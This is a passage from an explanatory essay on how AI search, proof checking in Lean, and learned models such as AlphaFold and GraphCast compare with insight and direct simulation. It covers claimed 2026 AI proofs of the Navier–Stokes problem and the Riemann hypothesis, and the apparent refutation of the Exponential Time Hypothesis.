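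Both papers come with proofs in Lean. A Lean check can guarantee that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the statement means what the paper claims. For example, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a mismatch between the Lean code and the paper for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof. For the ETH, Szeider (2026) found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses a somewhat weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

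Specialists differ in how they describe the result. Brunner and colleagues, writing in November, treat the hypothesis as false, while Molter writes "if the reported bounds hold". Eurasia Review also describes both results as claims. The disproof is probably right, since it has two separate constructions and a formal check behind it, but reviewers have not yet given their verdict.

### What a refutation would change

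The OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms would not make any practical solver faster. Szeider calculated that the better of OpenAI's two algorithms is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated that the guarantee for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best known methods only above about 2<sup>33,858</sup> clauses, even for formulas with one clause per variable. Working with Claude models, Majdoddin improved the algorithm and lowered this threshold to about 2<sup>420</sup>, or 10<sup>126</sup>, clauses, which is still far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm built in the same general way could help with unrestricted 3-SAT below about 2<sup>6,000</sup> variables.

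A refutation would matter more to theorists. Hundreds of papers use the hypothesis to show that some other problem has no fast solution, and NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of UC Santa Barbara counts about 50 of his own among those affected. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these results still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup> time for any fixed c below one. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent eventually exceeds n<sup>c</sup> for every such c.

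For example, researchers can translate a 3-SAT formula of size s into the problem of finding a round trip through about s<sup>2</sup> points on a flat map. A fast method for maps would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) implied that, for a map with n points, the exponent in the running time must grow at least as fast as √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n<sup>0.49</sup>, but not one of √n / log n.

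Some but not all other problems would also get subexponential algorithms. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) includes Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing a small set of points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. The result doesn't obviously apply if the chosen points must also be connected to each other. A natural formula for this condition takes about n log n variables for n points, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the claimed saving.

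The disproof does not settle whether NP-hard problems have truly fast solutions, and Impagliazzo sees no immediate threat to computer security. In Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, he adds that later work building on it might force people to strengthen their encryption. Even after decades of study, the leading experts could not agree on how hard this exactly defined problem was. Impagliazzo and Williams had expected different outcomes for the hypothesis. Williams had doubted it publicly for years, and told AFP in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt vindicated.

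### Forecasting the difficulty of everyday tasks

Forecasting is harder still for a task like recognising a face, which has no count of variables to start from. People tend to judge such tasks by how hard they find them. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that this is misleading, because computers could already do well at draughts and intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. To explain this observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, he argued that perception and movement had improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so people do the enormous amounts of computation involved without noticing. Abstract reasoning, he argued, is much more recent and feels hard because people are not very good at it.

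Moravec's paradox is at best a rough guide. It covers tasks on which people and machines differ, and leaves out the many that are easy for both or hard for both. It also doesn't indicate when machines will master a task. Computers learned to name the objects in photographs long before they could hold a good conversation, although vision evolved long before language.

Some forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT assigned a group of students to build a large part of a visual system over one summer, but reliable object recognition took until the 2010s. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in 2025, in one city and with an employee in the car. Good driving on an ordinary day was a poor guide to how close the goal was, because a driverless taxi must also handle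 rare situations, which take a very large number of miles to encounter.

Others were too pessimistic. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed it would take ten more years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Coulom knew the existing methods as well as anyone, but the next advance came from adding neural networks to them.

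Progress in mathematics has also surprised forecasters. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. A more extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge says he has proved with Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reports that the Lean community has verified the proof, and quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters had put the date at 2035 only a week earlier.

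### Open problems on a fixed budget

The fact that a problem is unsolved does not show how hard it is, since few people may have tried to solve it. A problem listed as open may also have been solved already. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions. The website listing the problems called them "open" only because its owner, Thomas Bloom, did not know of any solutions.

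In September 2026, Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 open problems. A model may spend up to $300 or 72 hours on each. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. All attempts together have reportedly solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

That comes to at least $44,000 per solved problem, but the average would not have helped much with planning. Any problem that a model solved within the limit cost at most $300, and most of the money was spent on problems that remain open. Nobody knows whether those need $1,000 of computation, $1 billion, or an idea that current models won't find however much is spent.

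### How to spend when the difficulty is unknown

A portfolio of methods can limit the risk of choosing a slow one. Suppose method A takes one second on half of all problems and 1,000 seconds on the rest, while method B is fast exactly where A is slow. Either method alone takes about 500 seconds on average. A computer that switches back and forth between them always finishes in about two seconds, and nobody has to identify the kind of problem first. With k methods, this never takes more than about k times as long as the fastest one for that problem. Levin's universal search is an extreme portfolio that contains every possible program.

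When there are many problems, it makes sense to give each a small computing budget first, then keep doubling it for those still unsolved. This solves the easy ones early, even though nobody could have identified them in advance, and wastes little on the others. Even if the computer starts from scratch in every round, the total computation for a problem is less than four times what it would have taken with the right budget from the start.

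The hardest decision is when to stop. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem is within a model's reach, and that if it is, each $300 attempt has a 10% chance of solving it. The first attempt then has a 5% chance of success. Every failure makes it more likely that the problem is out of reach. After nine failures, the chance that it is within reach has fallen to

0.9<sup>9</sup> / (1 + 0.9<sup>9</sup>) = 28%

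and the next attempt has only a 2.8% chance. If a solution is worth $10,000, an attempt is worth $300 only while its chance of success is at least 3%, so this is the time to stop. Someone who started out 90% sure that the problem was within reach should keep going for 29 attempts. The right amount to spend therefore depends heavily on the initial guess about difficulty, and the first person will sometimes stop too soon, since there is still a 28% chance that the model could have solved the problem.

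## When language models find proofs by massive search, is that computation or insight?

Whether a long search is affordable depends mostly on how good the guesses are. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If each attempt has probability p of finding a proof, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of finding at least one when p is one in a thousand, but only a 0.1% chance when p is one in a million. The weaker guesser would need a million attempts to reach 63%. Language models have made it practical to search for difficult proofs because their guesses are much better than random ones. They learn to guess well from a vast amount of human writing, and then from practice.

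### Propose, check and try again

Sunehag describes a typical system in which an ordinary program, called a controller, prompts the language model for a candidate answer, checks the answer with a verifier, and then returns it or tries again. The controller can put useful results from successful attempts into the next prompt, or developers can train the model to make similar attempts more likely, which is a form of reinforcement learning. Metz explains in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that AI companies started to rely on such training about two years earlier. It suits mathematics because answers there are right or wrong, whereas correctness is much harder to establish in creative writing or ethics.

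Partial feedback again makes the search much shorter. If a proof needs ten intermediate results and the model gets each one right one time in ten, it will write the whole proof correctly about once in ten billion attempts. If Lean checks each result separately, the model needs only about 100 attempts at individual results.

The formula overestimates a single model's success because its attempts are not independent. If a gap in the model's knowledge leaves it no chance of solving half the problems in a set, a million attempts will still solve at most half of them. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the model different hints or starting points.

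Checking also has to be cheap. Cook (2026) argues in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that AI has made formal proofs about ten thousand times cheaper to produce. He now uses them to check his work for short blog posts, which he would never do if he had to pay someone a week's salary for each proof.

### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. A network suggests the next step and estimates how much work remains, a tree search explores the suggestions, and Lean checks every step. To create practice material, a language model translated about a million ordinary maths problems into some 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Mistranslations did little harm because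 AlphaProof could still practise on the resulting statements.

On the hardest problems, AlphaProof resumes training after it receives the problem. A language model writes a very large number of variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof practises on these. Solving the easy variants improves its guesses on harder ones, until it may be able to prove the original statement.

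For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five of about 600 contestants solved. AlphaProof took up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours for all six problems. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored at the level of a silver medal.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for programs. It keeps a collection of scored programs and prompts a language model to change some of the best, then runs each changed program and adds the good ones to the collection. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used it to look for better ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The obvious way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a way that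 takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

Anyone can verify such a method by multiplying out the formulas. It also works when the entries are themselves blocks of numbers, so the saving grows with size. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, applying the 48-step method repeatedly takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. AlphaEvolve therefore produced algorithmic insight in the ordinary sense, and others can use the method without repeating the search.

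### What reinforcement learning adds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it more likely to use ones it already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given enough attempts, often hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made existing solutions more likely, and had made some others too rare to find.

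A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems per attempt. Training raises the chance to 80% on six of them and reduces it to zero on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the original model solves 0.2 problems on average and the trained model solves 4.8. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model solves 9.9 on average and the trained model solves 6.

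Wen and colleagues (2025) replied, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, that many of the original models' late successes were right answers reached by wrong reasoning. This seriously weakens tests that check only the final answer. For example, answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. When Wen and colleagues also required correct reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in every sampled attempt.

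Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to already contain a proof. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in a sense any proof it could write is already there. But improvements in each step multiply over a long proof. If a proof has 50 crucial steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will write the whole proof about once in a quadrillion attempts. Training that raises each step to 90% makes this about one in 200. Each step was already likely before training, but only after training is the whole proof likely enough to find in practice. Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence about the models tested, but they do not show that reinforcement learning can never produce something new in practice.

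By 2026, models were also solving problems that they had probably not seen. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge of ten research questions that mathematicians chose because they were unlikely to be in the training data. Within a week, AI systems had solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. But new problems don't always require new methods. Metz reports that when OpenAI and the startup Harmonic announced in January that their systems had solved one of Erdős's problems, some mathematicians pointed out that the solution was not very different from earlier human work.

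### How OpenAI's agents attacked Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize. It has four official versions, and solving any one of them wins the prize. Versions A and B require a proof that smooth flows stay smooth forever, while C and D require an example of a blowup and allow a smooth outside force to push on the fluid.

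OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found a blowup. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, its researchers set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Many copies of the model worked as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Separate groups received different versions of each problem.

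The researchers also gave the agents some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup in about 50 hours, with no outside force acting on the fluid. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and switched them to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

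They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to others. The OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared this role to a bumblebee pollinating flowers. The group that solved the problem had about 10,000 agents running at once and received this kind of guidance.

The solution came on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. It describes a whirl of fluid that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti. The whirl shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps its total energy finite. Several terms in the equations become enormous but cancel so precisely that the outside force remains smooth. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

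The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, which would take a person more than 700 years to read without stopping. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million. These estimates are rough because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run.

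The larger figure is the better measure of the cost of solving a Millennium problem this way, since OpenAI did not know beforehand which one it would solve. The same caution applies to the reported cost of ten other results that OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026, which was less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. If it had tried 1,000 problems to get ten solutions, each solution would have cost $200,000.

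### Who was first?

The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. According to Scientific American, they had been building on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa for about a year, with help from language models. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the pair released a blowup result for the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their work, including drafts they had kept in Codex.

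OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, and acknowledged that the pair's result on the forced Euler problem came first. It initially said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the company later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts.

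Even without any leak, the rumour was useful, because someone who believes a problem is within reach has good reason to keep trying long after a doubter would have stopped.

### What the Lean check covers

On 11 September the Clay institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. Under its rules, a solution must be in print for at least two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians before the institute considers awarding a prize. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

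The Lean check is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but much weaker evidence that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate the difference with the school-level problem of showing that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean check did not confirm the original argument.

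They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's release. One lemma in the paper controls the derivatives of a solution, which measure how sharply it varies, using four additional derivatives of the input. The closest Lean results need five, so they are weaker. For another estimate, the paper and the Lean code give different bounds and prove them differently. Bastounis and colleagues say the paper needs ordinary peer review, but they do not claim that it is wrong.

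Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, still thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, people who study the paper to understand the checked proof may be studying a different one.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper in which they claim a blowup with no outside force, which would be a stronger result. By late November, they had not released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so nobody else could fully check the paper.

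### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve its Millennium problem, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of existence only. Mint reports that on 10 November a committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, said it was satisfied. The committee had checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, and had published the code. But the 1,147-page written proof was still secret, and the committee members said they did not claim to understand it fully.

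The proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem, saw great complexity in Balaban's programme but no obvious obstacle. He believes "ten Balabans" would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, people already had the main ideas, and the model contributed an enormous amount of skilled work.

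The evidence is better for the Riemann proof, which Alpöge announced on 20 November and released as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof. They used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

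Two comparison tools also confirmed that Alpöge had proved the version of the hypothesis already in the library, not an easier statement under the same name, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran a separate check and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. His check also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

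The Clay institute has not decided whether to award a prize. Alpöge says that he steered the work towards a promising approach, and that Claude then "outpaced" him near the end. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the Fields Medal winner James Maynard, who was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that AI had produced the proof. He noted that no human yet fully understood it.

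Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Experts have not finished checking it. If the proof is correct, people could have solved the problem at about the same time without the model.

### What a proof is for

The UCLA mathematician Terence Tao argues that problems like these matter mainly for the understanding people gain while solving them. He compares AI solutions to machines that lift the weights for you at the gym. In a thread posted five days before OpenAI's announcement and summarised in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), he imagined a company using enormous computing power to solve Navier–Stokes in private, which would settle the problem but add almost nothing to mathematics.

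In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao also compares good open problems to a resource that AI is using up. He worries that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour can set off a huge automated effort.

Defenders of AI proofs can answer that people can study and reuse a checked proof. Sunehag gives two early examples of work that followed OpenAI's publication of its Navier–Stokes proof. One paper, posted the next day, used a language model to examine the Lean code and built on the theorem to prove a further result. Another explained part of the construction more accessibly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a draft that explains methods from the Riemann proof. AI can also help explain mathematics. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, says he has used it to understand mathematical ideas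 better, which he regards as the purpose of mathematics.

These examples weaken Tao's claim that such solutions add almost nothing, but they don't answer his point that people usually learn less from reading a solution than from searching for one. He compares OpenAI to a guide who finds a path to a hidden waterfall, so that people spend less time looking for other paths. How much people gain also depends on whether they can understand the result. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told *Scientific American* that a correct and understood proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics. So far the proof is correct, but very few people understand even parts of it.

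### Search, learned knowledge and human direction

Blind search can explain very little of the Navier–Stokes proof. Suppose a program had tested one string of symbols for each of the 130 billion tokens the agents produced. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, it would have covered all strings of six symbols and less than a fifth of those with seven. The written proof runs to more than 95 pages. Nearly all of that gap must be due to what the model had learned, what the agents could read and the feedback they received as they worked. The system therefore had a great deal of algorithmic insight, although no person programmed it in.

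Much of this knowledge came from mathematicians. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, a post on his blog What's new, that experts widely expected a blowup with an outside force. The model could also have learned from decades of work on related equations. But reinforcement learning had given it practice beyond imitation, and nobody had written down this particular proof.

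The search still mattered. About 100 agents were enough for the Euler equations, but OpenAI used 10,000 for Navier–Stokes, where the winning group needed to combine ideas from several groups. The staff guided the search by choosing the problems, noticing that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising, and moving agents and ideas around. By OpenAI's account, the agents worked out the mathematics themselves. Measuring how much the staff's decisions helped would require running the effort again without those decisions.

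Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof seems to have been more mathematical, since he says he chose the approach. The proof is also the case most likely to contain new ideas. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

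The mass gap, the rest of the Yang–Mills problem, may be a clearer test. Witten thinks there is no equivalent of Balaban's programme to build on there, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". If a model finds a proof soon, it will be much harder to argue that these systems only carry out plans people had already made.

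## Is it better to simulate nature step by step or to learn a shortcut?

Scientists know the physical laws that determine a protein's shape and next week's weather, so the obvious way to predict either is to start from the present state and apply the laws repeatedly. In recent years, neural networks trained on past cases have begun to answer some of the same questions better, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Unlike a finished proof, which a computer can check, these predictions have to be compared with measurements.

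### Folding a protein atom by atom

A protein is a chain of small units called residues, and it has to fold into a particular shape to do its job. Molecular dynamics simulates the folding by following every atom, usually including those in the surrounding water. A formula called a force field gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms. It treats chemical bonds roughly as springs, and adds the attraction and repulsion between atoms. The force F on an atom points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest. In the simplest version, the program uses it to update the velocity v and position x of each atom of mass m:

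v<sub>new</sub> = v + (F/m)Δt

x<sub>new</sub> = x + v<sub>new</sub>Δt

The time step Δt has to be about a femtosecond (10<sup>−15</sup> seconds), because the fastest bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds. Simulating a millisecond therefore takes a trillion steps, or about 32 years at 1,000 steps per second. Extra processors can speed up each step but cannot run the steps in parallel.

Even the fastest proteins take microseconds to fold, and by 2002 the longest folding simulation had covered a single microsecond. That year Folding@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers, replaced one long simulation of a tiny protein with tens of thousands of separate runs of 5 to 20 nanoseconds. If folding happens at a random moment, after ten microseconds on average, a 20-nanosecond run has only a 0.2% chance of showing it, but about 20 of 10,000 such runs should. The predicted folding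 speeds agreed well with laboratory measurements.

The company D. E. Shaw Research instead built Anton, a supercomputer designed only for molecular dynamics. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science* puts it at least ten times ahead of conventional machines. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues (2011), in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, used Anton to simulate 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 residues, in runs of up to a millisecond. They kept each protein near its melting temperature, where it folds and unfolds repeatedly. In about eight milliseconds of simulated time they saw more than 400 such events. For eight of the proteins, the typical folded shape was within 2 ångströms of the one measured in a laboratory. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

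One of the proteins the researchers first chose did not keep its known shape in simulation, so they replaced it with a close relative. Errors in the force field can cause this kind of failure. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* explains that the folded shape of many proteins is only slightly more stable than the unfolded chain, so even a minor error can make a simulation settle into a different state.

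### How AlphaFold skips the folding

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. It relies on evidence from evolution. Researchers turned to this evidence around 2010, when, according to *Starting at Go*, it was becoming clear that physics alone would not give atomic accuracy. Two residues that are far apart along the chain may touch once it has folded. If a mutation changes one of them, the protein may stop working unless the other changes to fit. Related proteins in different species therefore tend to have matching changes at those two positions. Researchers can work out which residues probably touch by lining up many related sequences and looking for these matching changes.

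*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that keeps one table for these sequences and another for every pair of residues, and uses each to update the other. It also updates the pairs in triangles, because distances in space have to be consistent. If residue A is 4 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A can be at most 9 from C. The last part of the network places the residues in space, and the whole network runs again on its own output to refine the result. AlphaFold finishes by adjusting the atoms with an ordinary force field, which removes chemically impossible details but does not make the prediction more accurate.

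In a 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted protein structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry. AlphaFold takes about a minute on one graphics chip (GPU) to predict the structure of a protein of 384 residues, not counting the search for related sequences. It also got the overall arrangement right for a protein of 2,180 residues, 27 times as long as the largest in the Anton study.

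AlphaFold contains a lot of algorithmic insight. Jumper and colleagues say that the physical and geometric knowledge in its design lets it learn far more efficiently from limited data. But this knowledge is mostly about shapes in general. For example, AlphaFold forms hydrogen bonds correctly although nobody gave it a formula for scoring them. It can predict a protein's final shape without simulating the folding because that shape depends mainly on the sequence. The final shape may be predictable even if the path of every atom is computationally irreducible.

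### Forecasting on a grid

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. It uses the equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation with the updated values. The model uses approximate formulas for processes smaller than a box, such as individual clouds. Halving the width of the boxes makes four times as many columns of boxes and usually requires time steps half as long, so it takes about eight times the computation.

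For years, the most accurate single weather forecast came from HRES, a physical model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It takes about an hour on a supercomputer to forecast ten days. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network that does this in under a minute on a single TPU. GraphCast still moves forward in steps. It uses the present weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

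Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast lead time, and GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them. But HRES's forecasts were more detailed, because its grid had over six times as many points at each level.

GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which favours blurred forecasts. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 20° or 30°. A forecast of 25° always has a squared error of 25. A forecast of 30° has a squared error of 0 half the time and 100 otherwise, which averages 50. So 25° scores best, even though that temperature will not occur. Similarly, a model that cannot predict where a storm will be may forecast a weak storm spread over a wide area. To check how much this had helped GraphCast, Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts to get the lowest error, and GraphCast was still better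 on 88% of the targets.

Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. DeepMind's GenCast starts each forecast from random noise and gradually refines it. ECMWF's AIFS ENS adds noise inside the network and is trained to minimise a different score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS is the average distance between the forecasts and what happened, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. In the example, a single forecast of 25° scores 5. An ensemble with half its forecasts at 20° and half at 30° also misses by 5 on average, but two of its forecasts picked at random differ by 5 on average, so it scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Training therefore now rewards the model for including both outcomes.

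### Where forecasters use them

ECMWF has run a single-forecast version of AIFS since February 2025 and the ensemble since July 2025, both alongside its physical model. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% lower than the physical model's. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better, but it underestimates their strength.

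Coarse resolution may partly explain such errors. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) gives AIFS's grid spacing as about 30 km, compared with 9 km for the physical model. When Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain on the southern Alps in 24 hours, both systems underestimated the heaviest rain, AIFS by a larger margin. In a French heatwave two weeks later, AIFS was closer to the observed temperatures.

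The US weather agency NOAA also uses learned models for forecasting. One produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing resources of NOAA's physical model, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. Britain's Met Office is more cautious. Its *Exploring future forecasting* (2026) describes physics-based simulation as still the foundation of the office's forecasts and warnings, and AI as a complement.

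### Who did the work beforehand?

Learned models are fast because training does much of the computation in advance, and every forecast reuses the result. Training GraphCast took four weeks on 32 TPUs, as much chip time as about 1.3 million of its forecasts. If each forecast needs 0.3% of the computation of a physical one, as at NOAA, the computation saved exceeds that used in training after about 3,900 forecasts. A centre that runs the model four times a day would reach that number in less than three years with one forecast per run, or in less than three weeks with 51.

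This calculation leaves out the computation behind the training data. GraphCast learned from 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather called a reanalysis. Meteorologists produce a reanalysis by running a physical model forward a few hours, correcting it with observations from weather stations, balloons and satellites, and repeating this through the decades. The model fills the gaps between the observations. Daryl Kleist of NOAA told reporters that much of the AI models' skill comes from training on such data. Most learned models also need a physical model every day, because their forecasts start from its latest estimate of the atmosphere.

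Google's newest weather model depends a little less on physics simulation. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes satellite images as direct input and makes a new forecast every hour. It is also trained on weather station data, partly because a model trained only on reanalysis picks up the biases in that data. But it still uses ECMWF's estimates of the atmosphere, both in training and as the starting point for its forecasts.

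AlphaFold learned from the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, which laboratories had determined. Jumper and colleagues say that determining a single structure takes months to years. Even at six months each, the total is about 50,000 years of work.

### Too few examples

AlphaFold becomes much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* (Liu, Neupane and Cheng, 2025) reports that these proteins, and proteins with a complicated arrangement of several parts, remain difficult for both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3. The paper's system lines up the sequences in different ways, uses AlphaFold to generate many candidate structures, and ranks them. It did better than standard AlphaFold 3 in a later round of the same contest, so extra search can partly make up for a shortage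 of data.

WeatherNext 3 had a similar problem in places with few weather stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas, where its temperature forecasts were strongly biased. To make up for the missing measurements, Rasp and colleagues added 2,000 imaginary stations an hour to the training data, with readings taken from ERA5 and HRES, which rely on physical models. This greatly reduced the biases.

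### Records and unfamiliar climates

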